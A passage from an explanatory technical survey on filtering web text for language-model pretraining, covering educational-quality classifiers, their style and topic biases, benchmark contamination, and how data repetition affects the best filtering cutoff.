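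Filtering also changes the associations between words. Penedo and colleagues looked at which words occur in the same documents as terms for gender, religion and age. In FineWeb, words for religions often appear with dating-site vocabulary, as in "christian dating" and "jewish singles". FineWeb-Edu has less of this and more associations typical of pages on history and health, such as "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy", so the filter seems to have replaced some stereotypes with more socially acceptable ones.

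### How much computing a filter saves

A three-point gain can take little extra compute on one benchmark and a lot on another, so Mizrahi and colleagues measured filters by how much training compute they save. Their compute multiplier is the compute needed to reach a given accuracy with unfiltered text, divided by the compute needed with filtered text. A multiplier of 4 means that a model trained on filtered text reaches that accuracy with a quarter of the compute. A multiplier below 1 means that filtering makes training less efficient for that benchmark.

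To estimate it, they trained 53 models per dataset, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 billion to 152 billion tokens. For each benchmark they fitted a curve to the models' prediction error on the correct answers:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other quantities are constants fitted to the results. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A second, S-shaped curve converts the error into accuracy. Together, the curves predict accuracy for any amount of compute, so the researchers could calculate how much compute a model needs on each dataset to reach the same score. They averaged the ratio of these amounts over the range of scores that models trained on either dataset can reach.

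The table shows three ways of filtering Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's web dataset. The first two keep the 10% of the text most similar to benchmark questions, either from the ten benchmarks listed or from 39 others. The third keeps the text that Nvidia labelled high quality using the DCLM classifier and two classifiers trained on model grades.

| Benchmark | Similar to these ten | Similar to 39 others | Nvidia's high-quality text |
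|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.4 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| PIQA | 9.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.2 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| SciQ | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| MMLU | 5.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| LAMBADA | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| TriviaQA | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| WebQuestions | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| WinoGrande | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| All ten | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

SciQ consists of school science questions. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage, and TriviaQA and WebQuestions consist of factual questions without answer choices.

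The score in the first column measures similarity to these benchmarks, so its savings are close to the most a filter could achieve and don't predict the savings from educational grading. Nvidia's text is a better guide, although only part of it was selected using model grades. It saves the most training on MMLU and ARC and very little on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, while LAMBADA requires more training.

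PIQA differs from the other benchmarks. A filter aimed at PIQA cuts the computing needed to reach a given PIQA score by nearly 90%, while a filter aimed at 39 other benchmarks needs two and a half times as much computing as unfiltered text. Evidently, the web has plenty of text that teaches a model how household tasks work, but a filter designed for other benchmarks removes it. Strict filtering therefore doesn't have to lower PIQA scores.

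### Recalling facts and continuing stories

MMLU tests knowledge, but the model only has to recognise the right answer among four, whereas TriviaQA and WebQuestions require it to produce the answer. Mizrahi and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models for 1.4 trillion tokens, much longer than the runs behind the savings table.

| Benchmark | Nemotron-CC, all text | Nvidia's high-quality text |
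|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 45.3 | 45.8 |
| WebQuestions | 27.6 | 24.7 |
| LAMBADA | 71.5 | 69.7 |

Filtering can raise a model's exam scores without improving its recall of facts. MMLU rises by more than 6 points while TriviaQA stays about the same. The drop on WebQuestions comes from a single pair of runs and could be chance, but it is probably real, because the score also fell from 21.1 to 17.5 in a shorter run of 140 billion tokens. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested DCLM's filter on another crawl, MMLU rose from 54.6 to 63.1 while TriviaQA slipped from 43.8 to 43.4.

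A filter can improve factual recall if the developer selects for it. Training on text chosen for its similarity to the ten benchmarks, which include TriviaQA, raised the TriviaQA score from 45.3 to 50.2. None of these benchmarks separately measures recall of rare facts, such as the history of a small town. A strict filter might remove the only page that mentions such a fact.

LAMBADA is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of fiction, and the drop on it looks too large to be chance. But filtering may not be the main cause, because Nemotron-CC contains much text that a language model has rewritten, and the high-quality part includes several rewritten versions of the same pages. In the shorter runs, a model trained only on original pages scored 67.2 on LAMBADA, one trained only on rewritten text scored 62.8, and one trained on the high-quality selection, which contains both, scored 63.6.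 Penedo and colleagues' perplexity figures avoid this problem because neither of their datasets was rewritten. They show a modest decline on books and a larger one on Reddit conversations. However, perplexity measures prediction, and a model that predicts novels slightly worse may still write a good story.

The declines also look less widespread across a larger set of tests. On the 39 other benchmarks, Nvidia's high-quality text raised the average from 45.0 to 47.7 in the long training run. Every category improved, including commonsense reasoning (70.8 to 72.8) and reading comprehension, which gained the most (62.2 to 68.2). A drop on HellaSwag and PIQA alone therefore doesn't show a general loss of common sense.

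### After post-training

All these scores come from models tested right after pretraining. Developers usually post-train a model before release to teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Post-training could shrink the score differences between datasets, for example by giving a model trained on FineWeb-Edu some of the informal dialogue it missed. It could also leave those differences unchanged, because it typically uses far less text than pretraining.

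Penedo and colleagues did no instruction tuning and suggest that tests closer to how people use models might be more reliable. Mizrahi and colleagues did not check whether their gains survive post-training either, but they cite the work on DCLM as a sign that such gains typically do. This gives some reassurance about the higher exam scores, but it is weaker evidence about the losses on dialect and informal writing. A developer would have to measure those losses in the finished model, with people who write that way.

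## What the score rewards, and why filtered text raises benchmark scores

Models trained on text with high educational scores do better in exams, but this does not prove that the text is good teaching material. A page can score highly because of its style or subject, and exam results can improve because the training data contains less low-quality text or covers the exam topics.

### A tea review in the style of Wikipedia

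*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tests how much style alone changes the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two Nvidia classifiers of the same design.

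| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Pages that passed a cutoff of 3 only after restyling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% or 7% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, about 7% in the abstract and 6% in the body. Either figure is large because the classifier kept only about 7.5% of Hugging Face's held-out pages, so restyling the whole web could nearly double the number of pages that pass.

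The score of one page, a personal review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it, rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and passes. The new version has a heading and calls the reviewer "a user", but it still only describes how long to steep the tea and where the chocolate sank. A post inviting readers to reply with a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. A description of a classroom activity on binary code barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.15.

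Part of the rise is legitimate, because FineWeb-Edu's rubric rewards a clear and consistent style, and a rambling page that becomes orderly may deserve another point. The tea review doesn't deserve a 3, though, because that score requires key concepts from a school curriculum. Qwen's rewriting also added some noise, such as a new sentence at the end of the binary code page recommending it to educators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that such noise makes their figures approximate.

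The researchers also scored 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Science pages scored among the highest, and restyling raised the average score in every area. They worry that people who want to plant text in training corpora could use restyling to get it past the filter.

### The grader's share of the error

The classifier may give this style high scores because the grader did. To check, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students grade 100 pages with FineWeb-Edu's rubric, with three students grading each page. They compared the results with grades from Llama 3.1 70B, a newer version of FineWeb-Edu's grader. The students' grades were 0.77 points lower on average. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that much of the problem comes from the grader, whose scores may be inflated.

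The choice of pages limits what we can conclude from the 0.77. The researchers started with the pages whose classifier scores changed most after restyling, then sampled from these so that each of the model's grades was about equally common. The sample therefore consists of pages where style affects the classifier's score unusually strongly, and a grader is probably most likely to make mistakes on such pages. The paper doesn't specify whether the students read the original or the restyled versions.

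Balancing the grades causes a second problem. The average grade in Hugging Face's held-out pages is about 1.3, but equal numbers of every grade from 0 to 5 average 2.5. Grades are noisy, so a sample with this many high grades will include many pages that the model happened to overrate, and a second reader will tend to grade them lower. Suppose that, over the whole web, people's grades and the model's had the same average and spread, and a correlation of 0.7. People would then grade the balanced sample about 0.36 points lower than the model did, even though the two averages were equal over the whole web. The 0.7 is an assumption, but the example shows that the sampling could account for perhaps half of the gap. A random sample of pages would give a better estimate of how much higher the model grades than people do.

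### Removing noise

If the score depends this much on style and subject, it is less obvious why high-scoring text makes better models. The filter may help mainly by removing bad text. Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple make the most detailed case for this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They studied the older kind of classifier, which learns to distinguish a trusted set of text from ordinary web text.

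Suppose half of the classifier's training examples come from the trusted set and half from the web. Let p_T(x) be the probability of drawing page x from the trusted set, and p_W(x) the probability of drawing it from the web. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from the trusted set is

s(x) = p_T(x) / (p_T(x) + p_W(x))

A perfect classifier would output exactly this. Dividing the top and bottom by p_W(x), and writing r(x) for p_T(x) / p_W(x), gives

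s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1)

The score s increases with the likelihood ratio r, so ranking pages by s is the same as ranking them by r. The top pages are much more common in the trusted set than on the web, but they are not necessarily the most typical of the trusted set.

Suppose short biographies make up 10% of a trusted set and 5% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the trusted set and 0.02% of the web. The biographies have a ratio of 2 and a score of 0.67. The physics problems have a ratio of 50 and a score of 0.98, so the filter takes them first, even though biographies are ten times as common in the trusted set.

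If the filter keeps pages with a ratio of at least τ, the selected text has the distribution

p_selected(x) = p_W(x) / Z = p_T(x) / (Z × r(x)) where r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 elsewhere

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The selection is therefore a reweighted version of the trusted set, without the parts that look like ordinary web text. Setting τ to 10 removes all the biographies. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that the removed parts are probably the worse ones, because the web contains so much noise.

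Their experiments fit this account. They trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from a large crawl. As filtering got stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, generally rose. But for every trusted set except ARC-Easy itself, the models' prediction error on that set fell at first and then rose again. They also divided one trusted set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth but made prediction of the bottom tenth much worse.

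They also found that training on filtered text can produce a more accurate model than training on the trusted set itself. Most trusted sets are too small to train on without repetition, so they built a large one. They used a classifier based on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, to select the top 20% of the crawl, and treated that text as a new trusted set. They then trained a second classifier to tell this set from the rest of the crawl and kept the 1% of text it scored highest. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new trusted set.

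This is good evidence that a filter can do more than imitate its reference text. But the trusted set in this test was a fifth of a web crawl, chosen by a classifier, not textbooks, so the result could equally be described as a strict filter outperforming a loose one.

Two other findings in the same paper suggest that noise removal is not the whole explanation. The top-scoring tenths of the trusted set were closer to ARC-Easy's questions in embedding space, so the filter was also selecting text that resembled the benchmark. The filtered text also failed the researchers' own test of cleanliness. They reason that training on the cleaner of two datasets should make a model better at predicting even the dirtier one, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but not when they compared text that the classifier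 had ranked as better or worse. They conclude that this kind of filter should be seen only as a way to align training with the benchmarks.

### Does this apply to graded filters?

The mathematics applies to FineWeb-Edu's filter in a weaker form. Let q(x) be the probability that the grader gives page x at least a 3, P the share of all pages that get at least a 3, and p_pass(x) the probability of drawing x from those pages. Bayes' rule gives

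q(x) = P × p_pass(x) / p_W(x)

Ranking pages by q is again ranking them by a likelihood ratio, with the pages the grader passes in place of the trusted set. Unlike the trusted set, these pages come from the crawl itself. A kind of page that is rare on the web is just as rare among the pages being graded, so its rarity doesn't raise its rank. Physics problems rank above biographies only if the grader passes a larger share of them.

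If the grader were consistent, a perfect classifier would keep exactly the pages the grader would pass. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts a page's average grade rather than its probability of passing, but the two should usually rise together.

The 53.8% result has no direct counterpart either. A comparable experiment would train one model on pages that Llama 3 passed and another on pages that the classifier passed, but Llama 3 graded only 460,000 pages and gave about one in ten of them a 3 or more, which is far too few for a pretraining run.

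Noise removal also explains FineWeb-Edu's own results poorly. A cutoff of 2 already removes nearly two-thirds of FineWeb's tokens, presumably including most of the spam, yet Emami Gohari and colleagues found that raising the cutoff from 2 to 3 improved the average benchmark score about as much as the cutoff of 2 had. Removing noise should also help almost everywhere, but the filter lowers scores on HellaSwag and PIQA and makes Reddit posts harder to predict. Noise removal may well explain some of the gain from light filtering, but it is a weaker explanation for the further gain at a cutoff of 3.

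### Selecting text that resembles exams

Mizrahi and colleagues tested directly what happens when text is selected to resemble a benchmark, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They applied their similarity ranking to one benchmark at a time, and to all ten together, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. These are some of the results:

| Text selected to resemble | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA |
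|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 78.6 | 50.8 | 74.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 48.1 | 81.1 | 58.4 | 81.0 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 74.1 | 61.5 | 82.0 |
| PIQA | 27.0 | 75.3 | 60.5 | 82.6 |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9 | 79.7 | 59.9 | 81.3 |

Each model does best on the benchmark its training text was selected for. The model trained on text that resembles PIQA scores only 2 points above guessing on MMLU, while the one trained on text selected for MMLU does badly on HellaSwag and PIQA. Training on FineWeb-Edu has a similar but milder effect, raising exam scores and lowering scores on HellaSwag and PIQA.

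The selected pages were not copies of the questions. Even the highest-ranked pages had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest question, where 1 means the embeddings point the same way. Leaked questions made almost no difference, since the average only fell from 62.5 to 62.3 when Mizrahi and colleagues removed web pages that overlapped with the test questions.

Aiming at benchmarks has a cost elsewhere. In longer runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, the researchers also tested their models on 39 other benchmarks.

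| Filter | Average of the ten benchmarks | Average of the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The filter aimed at the ten benchmarks ranks first on those and third on the other 39. The comparison on the 39 is not quite even, since one rival filter was aimed at them. They also come from the evaluation suite of the DCLM team, which chose the trusted set for its own classifier by testing candidates on benchmarks. Still, although the ten seem varied, including science, trivia, stories and household tasks, a developer who looked only at those would have picked the wrong filter for general use.

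Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb-Edu's cutoff by benchmark score, and their rubric favors textbook chapters with exercises and solutions, although nobody selected the pages by comparing them with exam questions. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that every filter has a target of this kind, whether or not its developers name it.

They also used the same method to select pages resembling collections of text instead of benchmarks. Selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia gave an average of 55.9 on the ten benchmarks, no better than the 56.0 for unfiltered text. So although Wikipedia's style raises a page's educational score, a preference for Wikipedia-like pages probably isn't what raises exam scores. Pages resembling arXiv's research papers gave only 52.6, which is hard to explain if filtering helps by removing noise, because such pages should contain little spam. The collections that gave the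 highest averages were artificial mathematics questions, at 60.4, and DCLM's mixture of instructions and simple explanations, at 60.2. Both consist largely of questions with answers, but that format isn't sufficient, because pages resembling Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, reached only 56.3.

### Copying only the topics and formats

The most direct evidence on FineWeb-Edu's filter comes from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*. They sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 topics, such as health or travel, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. They ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier over the corpus, kept the 29 billion tokens with the highest scores, and measured the mix of topics and formats. Then they built a second dataset with the same mix, but chose pages at random within each topic and format, regardless of score.

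They trained a one-billion-parameter model on each dataset.

| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine benchmarks | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 30.3 | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| Random pages, FineWeb-Edu's topics | 32.5 | 52.4 | 12.6 |
| Random pages, FineWeb-Edu's formats | 32.8 | 52.5 | 12.3 |
| Random pages, both | 33.2 | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| Pages with the highest scores | 34.3 | 54.2 | 14.7 |

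Copying the classifier's mix of topics and formats produced 73% of its gain on MMLU and 84% of its gain on the benchmark average. Picking the best-scoring pages within each topic and format added little to the benchmark scores but accounted for most of the rise in perplexity.

The percentages are imprecise because each is the ratio of two small differences. If chance moved the 53.8 by 0.3 points, the 84% would become about 73% or 96%. The models are also small, and their MMLU scores are not far above guessing. Even so, chance is unlikely to overturn the main finding that most of the gain comes from the pages' topics and types.

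The score favours pages that resemble exams. Wettig, Lo and colleagues used hundreds of tiny models to estimate which mix of subjects and formats suits each benchmark. For MMLU, the best mix had much more science and technology, followed by history and health, with more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, it had more about hobbies, fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. FineWeb-Edu's mix resembles the one for MMLU. When the researchers chose a mix to suit both benchmarks and took the highest-scoring pages within each part of it, HellaSwag rose from 56.0 to 62.5 and MMLU barely changed, from 34.3 to 34.2. The earlier loss on HellaSwag therefore came from missing subjects and formats, not from harm caused by educational pages.

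Removing noise could still explain part of this, since changing the mix of formats can remove many pages with hardly any usable text. The finding is also specific to FineWeb-Edu. For DCLM's classifier, copying the mix brought only 35% of the gain in the average score, so the choice of individual pages matters more there. The two classifiers also favour different websites. Su and colleagues compared the top 1,000 sites for each in one snapshot and found only 368 on both lists.

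### Leaked test questions

A filter that favours exam-like text can also favour actual benchmark questions, many of which are on the web, often with answers. In *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) mixed 35 such items from MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) into 99,965 FineWeb pages. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers.

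DCLM's classifier placed every item from MMLU and the mathematics set in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked these items consistently high, which is unsurprising given that its rubric mentions exercises with solutions. Godey and colleagues' own classifier did not rank them especially high. It was trained on grades for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, with no mention of education.

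If a filter keeps 5% of the text but all the leaked benchmark questions, those questions become 20 times as common in a training run of the same length. At FineWeb-Edu's 8%, they would be 12.5 times as common. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) found 14.1% of MMLU in a group of open pretraining datasets that included FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

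It is harder to tell how much this raises scores. Godey and colleagues compared MMLU questions that appear word for word in one open training corpus with those that don't. All ten models did better on the questions that appear, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. But some of these models were trained on other corpora, and the questions that circulate on the web may be easier or about better-known facts.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the effect of leaks more directly by recalculating a model's score with every leaked question marked wrong. This is a harsh correction, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without the leak. Two recent base models, from DeepSeek and Tencent's Hy3 series, lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. The same calculation for models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu would put an upper limit on how much of the four-point MMLU gain comes from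 known leaks.

### Better teaching per token

The idea behind phi-1 and FineWeb-Edu was that a model might learn more from a clear, well-ordered lesson than from the same facts scattered through a rambling page. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed about an eighth as many tokens as one trained on Matrix to reach the same MMLU score, which seems to support this idea. But a model would also need fewer tokens if its training text had less noise or covered more of the subjects MMLU tests.

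The way text presents its content could matter. Fang and colleagues trained models and then let them look up passages from the same datasets while answering questions. MMLU scores rose from 48.7 to 60.6 for the smallest training run and from 76.3 to 81.9 for the largest. The gains were nearly as large when the models could look up only about as much text as they had trained on, and when passages that overlapped with the questions were removed. The models had evidently failed to learn much of what was in their training data, so text that is easier to learn from could be worth more per token.

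Selecting for good writing alone does not seem to be enough to raise benchmark scores. Godey and colleagues filtered for linguistic quality and meaningful content rather than educational value. In a test judged by another language model, their models continued ordinary texts better than comparable models did, but they scored lower on benchmarks, especially MMLU and HellaSwag. The researchers also changed parts of the training software and had little compute for trial runs, so the filter may not be the only cause of the lower scores. In an early comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter models, their strictest selection did about as well as FineWeb-Edu on five benchmarks, which did not include MMLU.

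*Organize the Web* also suggests that better teaching explains only a limited part of the gain. If clear explanations were the main cause, random pages on the right topics should have lost most of the gain, but they lost about a quarter of it on MMLU and a sixth on the benchmark average. Better teaching could account for some or all of the lost part, and perhaps for more in larger models.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

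The three explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results in experiments like these:

| Experiment | If removing noise is the cause | If resemblance to exams is the cause | If better teaching is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a tenth of the filtered text with spam | Scores fall much further than if that tenth were just left out | Little extra loss | Little extra loss |
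| Write new questions on subjects the usual exams omit | Filtered text still helps | Filtered text helps little or does harm | Filtered text helps wherever it covers the subject |
| Train on the same facts as ordinary pages and as lessons | Little difference if both versions are clean | Little difference if neither version looks like an exam | The lessons win |

The last experiment is the most informative about teaching, because it keeps the subject fixed. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's method of rewriting pages covers most of the procedure. A developer could take clean pages, have a model rewrite them as lessons of equal length with no added facts, and train one small model on the original pages and another on the lessons. The test questions would have to cover facts that appear in both versions, and people would have to check a sample of the lessons, since Qwen sometimes added material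 despite its instructions.

Letting a model look up passages, as in Fang and colleagues' experiments, could provide a further check. One trained model would answer the same questions twice, first using filtered text and then using an equal amount of unfiltered text. If filtered text helps mainly because it contains more of the facts that exams test, it should also be more useful for looking up answers. If it helps mainly because it presents the same facts in a form that is easier to learn, its advantage should shrink, because the model no longer has to remember them.

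## How the best cutoff depends on compute and data supply

A stricter cutoff raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, so a long training run has to repeat what remains. The best cutoff depends on how many tokens the run needs, how large the model is, and how much distinct text passes each cutoff.

### Counting unique tokens

A dataset's published size can hide repetition because it includes near-copies of the same pages. By the estimate of Su and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu has only 0.2 trillion unique tokens at a cutoff of 3 and 1.1 trillion at a cutoff of 2. The average number of passes is

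passes = tokens drawn from the dataset / unique tokens in the dataset

Each of Nvidia's runs used 730 billion web tokens, which is about 3.7 passes at a cutoff of 3 (730 / 200) and about 0.7 at a cutoff of 2 (730 / 1,100). The run at the cutoff of 3 repeated text even though it used little more than half of the published dataset's 1.3 trillion tokens.

| Web tokens in the run | Cutoff of 3 | Cutoff of 2 | Nemotron-CC, original pages |
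|---|---|---|---|
| 350 billion | 1.8 passes | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 730 billion | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 trillion | 25 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 15 trillion | 75 | 14 | 3.4 |

The last column uses the 4.4 trillion unique tokens of original text in Nvidia's own dataset. Su and colleagues built the dataset for long training runs and used it for 7.2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens on which they trained an 8-billion-parameter model. That model scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which also trained on 15 trillion tokens. The two models differ in many ways besides the filter, but the result shows that a developer can train that long without relying on a tiny, strictly filtered set.

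The stricter cutoff may lose some of its advantage even when data is repeated only a few times. In IBM's runs of 350 billion tokens, a cutoff of 3 beat a cutoff of 2 by about a point, while in Nvidia's longer runs the two had equal average scores. At the stricter cutoff, the average number of passes over the data was 1.8 in IBM's runs and 3.7 in Nvidia's. However, the model sizes, benchmarks and accompanying text also differed, so repetition is only one possible reason.

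These are averages, and some pages have far more copies than others. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this by training 7-billion-parameter models on different samples of 138 billion tokens from DCLM. The model trained on a random sample of documents, which contains few copies, averaged 44.4 over 22 tests and scored 42.2 on MMLU. For another sample, each group of near-copies was kept or dropped as a whole, so the sample was as repetitive as the full dataset. The model trained on it averaged 34.1 over the same tests and scored 25.1 on MMLU, which is no better than guessing.

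When Fang and colleagues removed near-duplicates before sampling, the scores were 41.7 and 28.5, lower than those for the plain random sample. They conclude that documents with many copies tend to be better, so a random sample benefits from including more of them. A larger crawl also adds less new text than its size suggests. Near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM and 83% of another built from 20 times as many crawl files.

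### What another pass is worth

The usual rule of thumb for repeating data comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). According to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), they found that, for a fixed amount of compute, up to about four passes through a dataset are as effective as training on new text, but after that returns diminish and performance eventually levels off.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) sets out the simplest formula behind this kind of rule. If a dataset has n unique tokens, the first pass is worth n fresh tokens, the second nδ, the third nδ², and so on, where δ is a number below 1. After k passes, the total is

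n × (1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ)

Repeated data can never be worth more than n / (1 − δ) fresh tokens. In an invented example with δ = 0.9 and the 0.2 trillion unique tokens at a cutoff of 3, four passes are worth 0.69 trillion fresh tokens and ten passes are worth 1.3 trillion. Endless repetition would be worth only 2 trillion.

More recent experiments suggest that the formula underestimates the harm from repeating data. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, prediction error started to rise after too many passes, whereas the formula predicts that it levels off. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares the actual error with the error expected if every repeated token were new. The gap grew more than proportionally with the number of repeats, and it grew more steeply for larger models and smaller sets of unique text.

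The paper therefore adds a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes particular pages instead of learning general patterns. A repeated token still contributes to learning, but the penalty grows with each pass and eventually outweighs the benefit. Large models can overfit more easily than small ones, so a cutoff that worked well in a small trial run may leave too little text for the final model.

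### Ten passes over a tenth of the text

Repeating good text has diminishing returns, but a stricter cutoff may still be better if the alternative is training on worse text. Fang and colleagues compared these two options directly. DCLM-Baseline contains roughly the top 10% of documents in a larger web dataset, RefinedWeb, as ranked by DCLM's classifier, so ten passes through DCLM-Baseline take about as many tokens as one pass through RefinedWeb.

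The strictly filtered text did better across a wide range of compute, provided the researchers increased the weight decay. This training setting continually pulls the model's parameters towards zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise. The table shows results for 12.6-billion-parameter models trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. Scores are averages over 22 tests, adjusted for guessing.

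| Passes | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Ten passes worsened the result by 0.061 at the normal weight decay, and doubling the weight decay reversed more than half of that. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of passes. A developer who compares cutoffs at a single weight decay could wrongly conclude that the stricter cutoff leaves too little text.

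Repetition still did some harm, but the filter's benefit was larger. The result doesn't show that ten passes are best, since an intermediate cutoff might have beaten both datasets. The better datasets were also no more resistant to repetition. When Fang and colleagues repeated C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, prediction error on C4 text showed similar diminishing returns for all three.

For a given amount of compute, training is most efficient at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the table above. Fang and colleagues also found that if the strictly filtered dataset has too few unique tokens to reach that ratio, repeating it can be worse than a single pass through RefinedWeb. Repetition did less harm to small models trained for a long time than to larger models trained on the same number of tokens. When text is much scarcer than compute, they expect a couple of passes through RefinedWeb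 to work better than many passes through DCLM-Baseline.

### Repeating a small German dataset

Repetition becomes a problem sooner in German, which has hundreds of billions of tokens of web text instead of many trillions. Aynetdinov and colleagues ran classifiers for coherence, information value and educational quality on 496 million German web documents. About 5% of the documents, containing 28 billion tokens, passed all three filters. They trained 350-million-parameter models for 100 billion tokens on several selections.

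| Training text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average of six German benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 100 billion | 1.0 | 34.35 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1.0 | 36.48 |
| Informative | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.04 |
| Educational | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.62 |
| All three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.24 |

The strictest selection beat random text by 4.89 points, and HellaSwag scores rose along with those on the knowledge benchmarks. The lead was 5.14 points with one-billion-parameter models. Aynetdinov and colleagues then doubled the training to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes through the strictest selection, and both models still improved. The smaller model's average rose from 39.24 to 40.16, and the larger model's rose by 2.08 points to 44.05.

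The advantage also remained after instruction tuning. Three language models graded 1,000 answers from each tuned model. The 350-million-parameter model trained for 7.2 passes answered 19.7% correctly, compared with 11.2% for one trained on 200 billion tokens of random text.

Part of the difference may come from the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The researchers built a separate one for each selection, and it used 1.49 tokens per word for the random text and 1.32 for the strictest selection. The strictest selection therefore had about 13% more words than the random text in the same 100 billion tokens. The comparison with random text also makes strict filtering look more useful than it is, since moving from the informative text to the strictest selection added only 1.2 points.

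Repetition did not make up for poor selection. Another team's filter had left 21 billion tokens, mostly in short documents. Training on them for 4.8 passes gave an average score of 33.14, lower than training on random text. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this result to the weaker models used to grade and classify the documents.

### Does the best share grow with compute?

The best cutoff may change with scale even when no text repeats. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens in Nemotron-CC and trained models of many sizes on each version. The top 3% gave the best benchmark average with little compute, but looser selections overtook it as compute grew. They summarised the trend with the formula

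F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

F is the best percentage of tokens to keep, and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Because the exponent is 0.25, the best percentage doubles each time compute grows 16-fold.

| Training operations | Share given by the formula | Best of the four shares tested or projected |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | about 4% | 3% |
| 10^22 | about 13% | 10% |
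| 10^23 | about 22% | 30% |

Mizrahi and colleagues describe the trend as a rise from 3% to 30%, which is steeper than the rise their formula gives. The two differ because they tested only four shares, while the formula gives a smooth curve between them. With a pool of 8 trillion tokens, a developer planning a run of 10^23 operations would keep 600 billion more tokens by following their description than by using the formula.

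The formula applies under narrow conditions. Each model passed through its text only once, and model size and training tokens grew together in the most efficient proportion. The ranking measured similarity to the test benchmarks, so the percentages may not apply to educational scores. The runs used for the formula stopped at 6 × 10^21 operations, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation.

When they trained a model of fixed size for longer, the best share grew much more slowly. This matters because developers often train small models for a long time to make them cheap to run. The formula gives 37% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. But that is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, far outside the conditions under which the formula holds.

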